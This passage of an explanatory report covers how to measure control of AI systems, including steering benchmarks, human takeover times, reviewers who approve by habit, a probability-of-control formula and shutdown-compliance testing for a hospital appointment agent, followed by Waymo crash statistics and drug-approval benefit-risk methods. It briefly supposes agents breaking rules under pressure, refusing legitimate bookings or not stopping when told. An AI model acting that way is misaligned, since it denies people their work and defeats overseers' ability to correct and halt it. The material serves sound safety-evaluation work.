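| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
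| Activations, main direction of variation | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Activations, average difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Activations, trained direction | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades at finer levels. It did for the activation methods, the best of which fell to about 1.0 for exact wording on the other two models, but prompting did about equally well at every level. A likely reason is that a prompt can name the required word, whereas a change to activations has to make the model produce the word without naming it.

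Steering can also change a model's behaviour as intended but make it worse at its task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores control together with task performance, using three small open models. One part checks whether the model follows simple format rules, such as writing in lowercase or ending with "Hope this helps!". Another gives the model a request and a set of tools. The model must call the right tool, ask for missing information or recognise that no tool fits, and a follow-up then tests whether it can complete the task. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, and the best activation method differs from row to row.

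| Test | No steering | Prompt | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a format rule | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Makes the right first decision about tools | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Also completes the follow-up | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Succeeds over a longer conversation with tools | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Tells safe commands from unsafe ones | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |

Measuring only first decisions would have favored the activation methods, although prompting led to more finished tasks. Activation methods could also have large side effects. When Cai and colleagues tried to shorten the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, one activation method cut its length by 23% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 30% and lowered accuracy only to 47.2%.

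The safety results are the least encouraging. No method sorted more than 51% of the commands correctly on any of the three models, and random guessing would get half right. The test also measures only whether a model recognises an unsafe command, not whether steering would keep the model from running one.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether steering still works when conditions change. They chose one strength for each method in advance and kept it fixed, as a company would have to do with a product in use. Each method then had to control the behaviour reliably on ordinary inputs, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep its effect under stress. The stress tests included role-play instructions, reworded templates and Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

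For refusing requests, the researchers report all three gates for eight combinations of model and method. None of the eight passed the control gate. Four preserved the model's abilities, and one passed the stress gate. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77, but in Base64 the probability was only 0.51. (A model this small may simply be unable to read Base64, which would lower its score whether or not the steering still worked.)

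The one success under stress shows a weakness in the scoring. Ding and colleagues divide the probability under the worst stress by the probability on ordinary inputs. Llama-2-7B-Chat kept 66% by this measure and failed, while Gemma-7B kept 83% and passed. Yet Gemma's probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is below Llama's under stress. Gemma passed because its probability on ordinary inputs was already lower. A buyer should ask for the level of control under stress as well as the share retained.

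The models in these three studies have at most 13 billion parameters and are far weaker than the models companies sell today. The prompting results matter most for the hospital, because a customer who rents a commercial model usually can't alter its activations.

### From style to dangerous actions

A model that reliably follows an instruction to write in lowercase may still do something dangerous that it was told not to do. One reason is that people can tolerate more failures of a format rule than of a rule that prevents harm. Following a format rule 95.6% of the time is a good result, because a stray capital letter does no damage. An appointment agent that followed the rule "never cancel a visit without the patient's consent" equally often would break it in 44 of every 1,000 cases where it applied.

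Style is also visible in the text, whereas the danger of an action depends on its context. Deleting a duplicate appointment is routine, but the same command is harmful if the second appointment was real. Cai and colleagues note that a harmful task may contain harmless steps, such as inspecting a file, and that a benign task may lead to an unsafe operation. Steering a model away from the word "delete" would therefore block useful work, and the model could still lose a booking in other ways.

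Finally, a test of tone doesn't put the instruction in conflict with the task, because a model can sound enthusiastic and still answer the question. In real use, a caller may press for a cancellation that the rules forbid, or an agent may be able to finish its task only by breaking a rule. SteerEval leaves out multi-turn conversations, tool use and safety-critical subjects, so it can't detect when a model stops following its instructions under such pressure.

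The hospital could test this on a copy of its database. It would give the agent a mix of tasks that can be completed only by breaking a rule and similar tasks that can be completed within the rules. It would then count how many times the agent broke a rule and how many legitimate bookings it refused to make. The second count is needed because an agent that refused every task would break no rules.

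### How quickly people take over

When an attempt to steer an AI system fails, a person may have to step in. Ellims and Monkhouse review research in which drivers took from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds to brake. A car moving at 100 kilometres an hour travels 9 metres in 0.32 seconds and 111 metres in 4 seconds.

They explain much of this range by whether the driver has a practised response. An automatic reaction usually takes less than half a second, while a conscious decision takes longer and is less certain to be right. In their own experiment, they made a wheel motor produce the wrong force while someone was driving, which pulled the car to one side. Over 89 runs, the drivers generally began to correct the steering within half a second, much as they would in a gust of wind. But one of them took at least a second to respond on first seeing a car ahead signal an emergency stop with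 flashing amber lamps. The second case is a single anecdote, and the 89 runs do not represent 89 different drivers, but the contrast fits the earlier research they cite.

Those drivers already had their hands on the wheel, but someone supervising automation must first notice that something is wrong. Experimenters can measure the difference this makes on a test track by having half the participants supervise an assistance system while the other half drive normally. Everyone follows a lead car for half an hour, until it swerves away and reveals a stationary dummy. If the supervising group brakes later or crashes more often, the difference comes from their role, because both groups face the same emergency.

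Takeover times are hard to compare if every team tests a different emergency and defines a successful response differently. ISO's *Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) therefore advises on test scenarios, measures and settings. Such experiments may soon affect which vehicles are allowed on the road. The Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering an assessment of how driver and vehicle interact as part of the approval of new vehicle types, according to the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025).

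A receptionist who takes over a call from the agent has to find out what the caller wants and what the agent has already done, so she can't react by reflex as a driver can when taking the wheel. Reading a 300-word transcript at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds, while a caller with chest pain waits. The hospital could shorten the wait by having the agent's software display a two-line summary, but an error in the summary would mislead the receptionist who is supposed to correct it.

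### Missed errors and approval by habit

Many agents ask for approval before they act, so the reviewer doesn't have to rush. The reviewer may still approve a wrong action. Extra effort discourages corrections, as in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, and approval screens often let reviewers accept with one click but require them to fill in a form to object.

Approval can also become a habit, and ordinary performance figures may not reveal this. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 bookings and 990 of them are right. A receptionist who approves everything without reading makes 990 correct decisions. A careful colleague who catches eight of the ten errors but mistakenly rejects ten good bookings makes 988. The careless receptionist is more accurate, and as the agent improves, it becomes harder to tell her from someone who is checking.

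The hospital can separate them by planting known errors among the proposals and blocking those errors from taking effect. If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for her true miss rate. If she catches 45, her catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 62% to 85%. To look for habit, the hospital should compare errors of equal difficulty from her first week and her tenth, or from the start and end of a shift. A falling catch rate means that the protection is weakening, even if the agent hasn't changed.

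The planted errors must be rare, however, because people may look more carefully when they expect to find something. A reviewer who meets errors in one in 10 bookings during the test could do much worse when the real rate is one in 100.

### Acting before the harm is irreversible

A fast reaction is useful only if it is fast compared with the harm. A simple measure of control is therefore the probability that three stages together finish in time:

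P(control) = P(detection time + decision time + intervention time < time until irreversible harm)

Suppose the appointment agent cancels a visit by mistake. Staff can restore it until another patient takes the slot. A slow agent keeps every cancelled slot empty for 30 minutes. A fast agent offers the slot to the waiting list immediately, and somebody takes it after five minutes. The staff are the same in both cases, with these invented times:

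| Stage | Possible times |
|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute (50%), 6 minutes (30%) or 60 minutes (20%) |
| Decision | 1 minute (60%) or 4 minutes (40%) |
| Intervention | 1 minute (90%) or 10 minutes (10%) |

With the slow agent, staff succeed whenever they detect the error within six minutes, because even the slowest decision and intervention then bring the total to only 20 minutes. The probability of control is 80%. With the fast agent, they succeed only if each stage takes one minute, since the next quickest combination takes six minutes in total. If the stages are independent, the probability is:

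0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27

For every 100 mistaken cancellations, 20 patients would lose their slots with the slow agent and 73 with the fast one, even though both agents make the same mistakes and have the same off switch.

The two agents also need different remedies. Letting staff restore a visit without asking a supervisor, so that every decision takes one minute, raises the probability from 27% to 45% for the fast agent but doesn't change it for the slow one, which needs better detection. For the fast agent, the easiest improvement may be to hold each cancelled slot for half an hour, which raises the probability to 80% without changing the staff or the model. If harm follows within seconds, only an automatic check can act in time.

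The stages may not be independent, since all three could be slow on a busy morning. With the same percentages for each stage, the fast agent's true probability of control could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how often the quick times coincide. The hospital should therefore time whole episodes in unannounced drills instead of multiplying separate averages. If staff succeed in 24 of 30 drills, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could be as low as 61%.

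*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for vehicles that have no driver to take over. It would measure how well a vehicle hands control to its own backup system. Half of the paper's authors are from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. For each type of fault and each set of driving conditions, testers would record how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, start the backup and reach a safe condition. They would compare these times with the interval before the fault becomes dangerous. The vehicle's class, from T0 for a seamless handover to T3 for no workable backup, would depend on the lower confidence limit of its success rate, so that a company could not earn a good class from a few lucky tests.

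Shinde and colleagues also compare the class that engineers claim based on the design with the class that test results support. A truck designed to pull over onto the shoulder might be rated T1 on most roads but T3 where the shoulder is blocked. Under their proposal, a gap of two classes invalidates the claim for those conditions, and the company must change the truck or keep it off such roads. The hospital's off switch needs the same comparison, because a switch that works on a weekday afternoon may be useless at night if the only person with access is asleep.

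Intervention also depends on whether the agent stops when told to. Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 requires the company's models to accept shutdown, but such a rule doesn't measure compliance. To measure it, testers would have to send stop instructions at random moments during realistic tasks, including when the task is almost finished, and record how often and how soon the agent stops acting. A switch that cuts the agent's access to the database is more dependable than an instruction to the model, because it works even if the model doesn't stop.

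Stopping an AI system at the wrong moment can also do harm. An agent may move a patient's appointment by cancelling the old one and then booking the new one. If someone halts it between the two steps, the patient has no appointment. Similarly, a truck that stops in a motorway lane to avoid one crash may cause another, so Shinde and colleagues would record where the vehicle comes to rest. In software, engineers can combine the two steps into a single database operation that either completes fully or has no effect. Staff can then stop the agent at any moment, and the patient will still have one of the two appointments.

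## Crash records and the approval of automated vehicles

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its safety depends mainly on how well the software drives. The harm caused by driverless taxis is also better documented in public records than that of any other kind of AI system. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo, the largest American operator, also publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its cars with human drivers in the same cities.

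### Positive risk balance

The usual standard for this comparison comes from a 2017 report by the German transport ministry's ethics commission. The commission held that a state should license automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It called this a positive balance of risks and accepted the risks that technology can't remove as long as the balance stays positive. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the German car industry has since used positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety.

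In its simplest form, the standard requires this ratio to be below 1:

rate ratio = (harms per mile with the software driving) / (harms per mile with people driving)

Evaluators must choose which harms to count in the formula, and which drivers and roads to use for comparison. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous number of miles of driving.

### The miles needed to judge deaths

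Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse than the human one. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives:

n = −ln 0.05 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The requirement also depends on the baseline fatality rate. Koopman and Widen cite one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. These baselines would require 222 million and 575 million miles without a death, respectively.

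By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. But people had died in crashes involving its cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, but at least two followed. In January 2025, a car travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo (humanoidliability.pages.dev, *waymo 2025 incident tracker*). In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the path of another car (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026). Both crashes count even if the Waymos did nothing wrong, because the human baseline also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless.

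However, the national death rate is a poor baseline for a single fleet. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes one death and the miles of both cars. A fleet that owns one of the cars records a fatal crash over its own miles alone, which makes the fleet look worse. Counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes, for both the fleet and human drivers, removes this bias. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's mileage.

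If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, the chance of two or fewer would be:

e^(−5.98) × (1 + 5.98 + 5.98²/2) ≈ 0.06

The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it falls just short of 95% confidence. It could also be missing a fatal crash. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. If all three were fatal, there would be a 15% chance of seeing so few fatal crashes even if Waymo's cars had them as often as human drivers do. Waymo considers its mileage too small to judge deaths and doesn't report them separately. After the data ended, a man died in Dallas in August 2026 when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

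### The IIHS study

Less serious crashes are common enough to give a clearer answer, but automated vehicle operators and human drivers report them differently. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. So Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, had to make the two sets of records comparable.

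The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a person was driving, and two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and kept both groups, which together make up 22% of the 736. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, 64 of them in driverless operation.

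Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles, none of them on freeways, and had 64 police-reported crash involvements. On similar roads in the same cities and years, human drivers had 900,509 such involvements in about 222 billion miles. The rates per million miles are 64/50 = 1.28 for Waymo and 900,509/222,000 = 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate is 68% lower.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% range) | Human rate | Difference |
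|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.63) | 4.06 | −68% |

The ranges in the table allow only for chance. A count of random events typically varies by about its square root, which is 8 for 64 crashes. Allowing twice that in either direction gives 48 to 80 crashes, or 0.96 to 1.60 per million miles, close to the exact range in the table. Waymo's rate is 60% to 75% lower than the human rate. In San Francisco, the top of the range is only just below the human rate. The Austin figure, which IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds to 4% higher, is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. It is consistent with anything from an eighth of the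 human rate to nearly four times that rate.

The researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report affects the result more than chance does. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes before the researchers removed those they thought people wouldn't report, which left 64. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. The two rates would be equal if people reported 203 of the 372 to the police. That is unlikely, since Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. This comes to about 180 of the 736 crashes, close to the 159 they selected.

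### Waymo's figures and the mix of crashes

Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and concentrates on outcomes that are harder to overlook than minor damage.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

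The first row compares about three crashes with the 58 that the benchmark predicts, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the data behind them, and Teoh and colleagues found almost the same reduction in injury crashes (81%).

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline, however, and the two analyses use very different ones. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted figures for the whole urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own baseline but only 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues.

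Types of crash can be compared without mileage data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports from all operators, then compared the mix of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times as large, depending on definitions), as did crashes involving no other road user (0.19 to 0.56 times). In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car ran into another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle ran into it.

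These shares don't show whether a fleet is safe, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares. The reports also come from the operators, and the language model's output tended to follow their point of view. It identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result.

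Jang also measured the effect of empty cars, which have nobody inside to be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain everything, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag crashes are as far below the benchmark as its injury crashes.

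### Operators without published mileage

Teoh and colleagues attributed 41 driverless crashes to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped its driverless service in October 2023. That would be about one crash per million miles, well below the human rate, if Cruise's cars had driven 40 million miles, but about eight per million, twice the human rate, if they had driven 5 million. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of them.

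According to Understanding AI, Tesla removes almost all the important information, including the crash descriptions, from its public reports. In China, Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends that authorities require companies to report incidents together with how far and in what conditions their vehicles drive.

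### Testing and approval before release

A company about to release its first driverless car has no crash record for it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what testers can learn before release. It reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track.

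The first test resembled a driving exam covering 14 skills. The researchers ran between 33 and 99 cases for each skill, repeating each case three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware passed six. It handled traffic lights and pedestrians at marked crossings without a collision, but it crashed in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed outside a marked crossing.

The second test estimated a crash rate. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so the simulator made other vehicles behave dangerously more often, and the researchers then corrected for this. For example, if a simulator makes a dangerous lane change 1,000 times as common as it really is, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Autoware's estimated rate was about 3,000 crashes per million miles, compared with 3 per million for human drivers.

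Testers can detect a system this bad with little testing, because even in ordinary traffic it would have a 95% chance of crashing within 1,000 miles. But showing that a good system is no worse than human drivers would take about a million miles without a crash, so testers have to rely on simulation. The simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones, but the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so the test couldn't detect perception errors. They also drove a Tesla on the real track, where it passed all ten cases covering two of the skills, but ten passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

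Regulators differ in what they require before release. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and many federal test procedures assume that a vehicle has a driver's seat and a steering wheel. Some states, including California, require permits. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require an authority to assess the maker's safety management and test the vehicle. The rules give an example limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, and confirming it on the road would take about 750 million miles without a death. Makers therefore have to rely mainly on simulation, track tests and analysis to show that a vehicle meets such a limit. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average for all drivers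 because that average includes drunk and tired driving.

Waymo bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It later checks that argument against crash statistics. ITF recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios in their approval tests, because manufacturers may otherwise design vehicles to pass a known list.

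### Early release and its critics

The RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) argued for releasing automated cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, for instance by 10%. In most of the futures it modelled, waiting for nearly perfect cars led to more deaths.

Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads and automated cars take over 10% of the driving. If these cars are 10% safer, they save 400 lives a year. If a version that is 90% safer arrives after ten years either way, releasing the first version now saves 4,000 more lives than waiting. But the better version would save 3,600 lives a year, so a scandal that delayed it by 14 months would cancel the gain. Teoh and colleagues describe how one notorious crash was enough to shut down Uber's driverless programme and another to shut down Cruise's. But experience on the road may also bring the better version sooner,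 which is an important part of Kalra and Groves' case for early release.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, regard positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They also doubt that the public will accept a small improvement, citing research in which people found automated cars tolerable if they were four or five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars are about three times as safe by the IIHS study's overall crash rate, and five to six times as safe by Waymo's injury figures.

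One of their objections is that crash comparisons use mismatched baselines. A new car on dry, empty streets may have fewer crashes than the average human driver in a 12-year-old car, even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen cite an estimate that one driving automation feature raised the crash rate by 11%, although cars using it still had a much lower crash rate than the national average. Newer data resolve much of this problem for Waymo. Both sets of comparisons above use local human drivers and exclude freeways. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. But the comparisons include almost no driving in snow, and mileage records don't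 separate sober drivers from drunk ones. Crash rates therefore can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver.

A good average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but based on only three crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had recorded 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark, 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93, and 8 with motorcyclists, compared with 43. These figures largely rule out a transfer of risk to any of these three groups as a whole. The published figures don't separate out smaller groups such as children, wheelchair users and road workers, so a transfer of risk to them can't be ruled out.

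Average crash rates are also weak evidence about negligence. Courts don't excuse a driver for running a red light on the grounds that he drove safely for 40 years, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for software. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the others also seemed to be the fault of other road users. Where a Waymo may have contributed, it had usually stopped in a bad place. One stopped in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, a car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The review relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions, so it is weaker evidence about fault than about what hit what.

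Crash counts omit dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, but more incidents followed, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). The same page describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, also warns that software fixes have not solved every problem. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Investigators can't use Waymo's average crash rate to decide whether the car should have been going more slowly, so they have to examine that street at that moment.

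The newer data are least useful for answering the objection about common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many vehicles at once. Mileage statistics treat crashes as independent, but the cars in a fleet share their software. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. NHTSA's investigation covers about 3,067 Waymo vehicles. If a faulty update gave each of them a 1% chance of a serious crash before engineers could withdraw it, about 31 would have one, ten times as many as in Waymo's entire record. Exposure to this risk is measured in updates, not miles. After 50 updates without a disaster, the chance that an update causes one could still be as high as 6%. Sending each update to a few cars first would reduce the damage from a faulty one.

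Software updates and expansion to new cities also make old miles less relevant. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) proposes that insurers treat each city and software version as a partly new risk. In its model of four cities, a city's own crash record gets between 12% and 46% of the weight in estimating its risk, and the average across cities gets the rest. Waymo's published comparison combines all software versions, so a worse new version could go unnoticed for some time.

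### Which other AI systems could be judged this way?

Crash rates are a workable measure of safety for driverless taxis because exposure can be counted in miles, human drivers provide a baseline, the cars stay within a known area, and a crash is usually obvious at once. Other uses of AI meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| Use | Unit of exposure | Human baseline | Bounded area | Do harms show quickly? |
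|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Mile | Police and mileage records | Approved streets | Yes, for crashes |
| Hospital appointment agent | Call | Receptionists, if the hospital measures their errors | A fixed set of tools, though callers can say anything | Lost bookings do; missed emergencies need follow-up |
| AI that reads cancer scans | Scan | Radiologists reading the same scans | One type of scan | No, a missed tumour may take years to appear |
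| Coding agent | Accepted change | Programmers doing similar work | One code base, if the company limits access | Some do; security flaws may stay hidden |
| General-purpose chatbot | No unit fits all uses | None for many uses | No | Some do, others may never be traced |

A chatbot's makers could calculate a useful rate for one kind of request, such as questions about overdoses, if they could identify those requests and find out what happened afterwards. The rate would apply only to that kind of request.

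The appointment agent is closer to a taxi, but its most serious harm is rare. In the earlier example, ten callers a month describe an emergency and receptionists miss 1% of them. To show with 95% confidence that the agent does no worse, the hospital would need about 300 emergency calls without a miss, which would take 30 months. Thirty similar hospitals using the same agent could collect that many in a month if they checked what happened to every caller. But a faulty update could affect all thirty, so they should install each update on different days.

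## Clinical trials and the approval of medicines

Records from thirty hospitals would show how often the appointment agent misses an emergency, but not whether patients do better with it than without it. Drug developers face the same problem, because many patients recover or get worse whatever they take. They therefore choose at random which patients get the new medicine.

### From the first dose to approval

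In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts how Congress responded by requiring companies, from 1938, to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. From 1962, companies also had to show in clinical trials that the drug worked.

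A company usually tests a drug in three phases before approval. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take small and then larger doses, which shows how the body handles the drug and how much of it people can tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug while researchers look for signs that it works and choose a dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

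In phase 3, a computer usually assigns each patient at random to one treatment or the other. The groups then differ only by chance, even in characteristics that nobody measured. Often neither patients nor doctors know which treatment each patient is getting, so their hopes can't influence what they report. Researchers also count patients in their original group, even if they stop taking the drug. A trial of the HIV clinics' messaging tool, for example, would have compared everyone offered it with everyone not offered it, whether or not they replied to the messages.

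Approval covers only the use stated on the label. A company that has tested a drug in adults with thyroid cancer can't advertise it for children or for lung cancer, although doctors may still prescribe it for those uses.

### Weighing benefits against harms

Every drug can do harm, so the FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the form that FDA reviewers fill in. The form has rows for the condition, existing treatments, the new drug's benefits, and its risks and ways to manage them. For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. They then write an overall judgement.

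The rows on the condition and existing treatments help the FDA judge how much risk is acceptable. It tolerates more risk and uncertainty in a drug for a deadly disease with no good treatment than in a preventive drug for healthy people. It may refuse a drug that some informed patients would choose to take, because it weighs benefits against risks for the whole intended population. It can also limit the label to a group in which the benefits are larger or the risks smaller, much as the hospital could release its agent for only some calls.

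European Union law requires regulators to refuse a medicine if its benefit-risk balance is unfavourable or the evidence that it works is insufficient. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014), the agency's committee describes a medicine's effects impartially before judging how much each matters. Since 2015, the agency's assessors have summarised the most important effects in an effects table.

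The first table that the agency published was for lenvatinib, a thyroid cancer drug. Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, reproduces it. In the trial, 261 patients took lenvatinib and 131 took a placebo. Half of the placebo group had died or seen their cancer progress after 3.6 months, compared with 18.3 months in the lenvatinib group. If progression happens at a constant rate, the share of patients still free of it after a year is:

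placebo: 0.5^(12/3.6) = 9.9%

lenvatinib: 0.5^(12/18.3) = 63.5%

The number needed to treat is how many patients must take a drug for one more of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the difference between the two shares, so here it is 1/(0.635 − 0.099), or about 1.9. The number needed to harm is the same calculation for a side effect.

| Effect | Placebo | Lenvatinib | Extra cases per 100 patients | Patients treated per extra case |
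|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of progression after a year (estimate) | 9.9% | 63.5% | 53.6 | 1.9 |
| Severe high blood pressure | 3.8% | 42.9% | 39.1 | 2.6 |
| Severe protein loss in urine | 0% | 10.7% | 10.7 | 9 |
| Severe liver problems | 1% | 10.7% | 9.7 | 10 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0% | 9.2% | 9.2 | 11 |
| Severe calcium deficiency | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9 | 20 |
| Death caused by the treatment | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3 | 43 |

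To decide from these numbers whether the drug is worth taking, someone has to judge how bad each harm is. Suppose a patient who is free of progression after a year counts as +1 and each severe side effect as −0.1. Before counting the deaths, 100 patients gain 53.6 − 7.4 = 46.2 points. If a death caused by the treatment counts as −10, the balance is 46.2 − 23 = +23.2. If it counts as −30, the balance is 46.2 − 69 = −22.8. The balance changes sign when a death counts as about −20, and a trial can't show whether that weight is right.

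The balance also depends on how precisely the trial measured the death rate. The 2.3% is based on six deaths, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. At 5%, even a weight of 10 would make the balance slightly negative.

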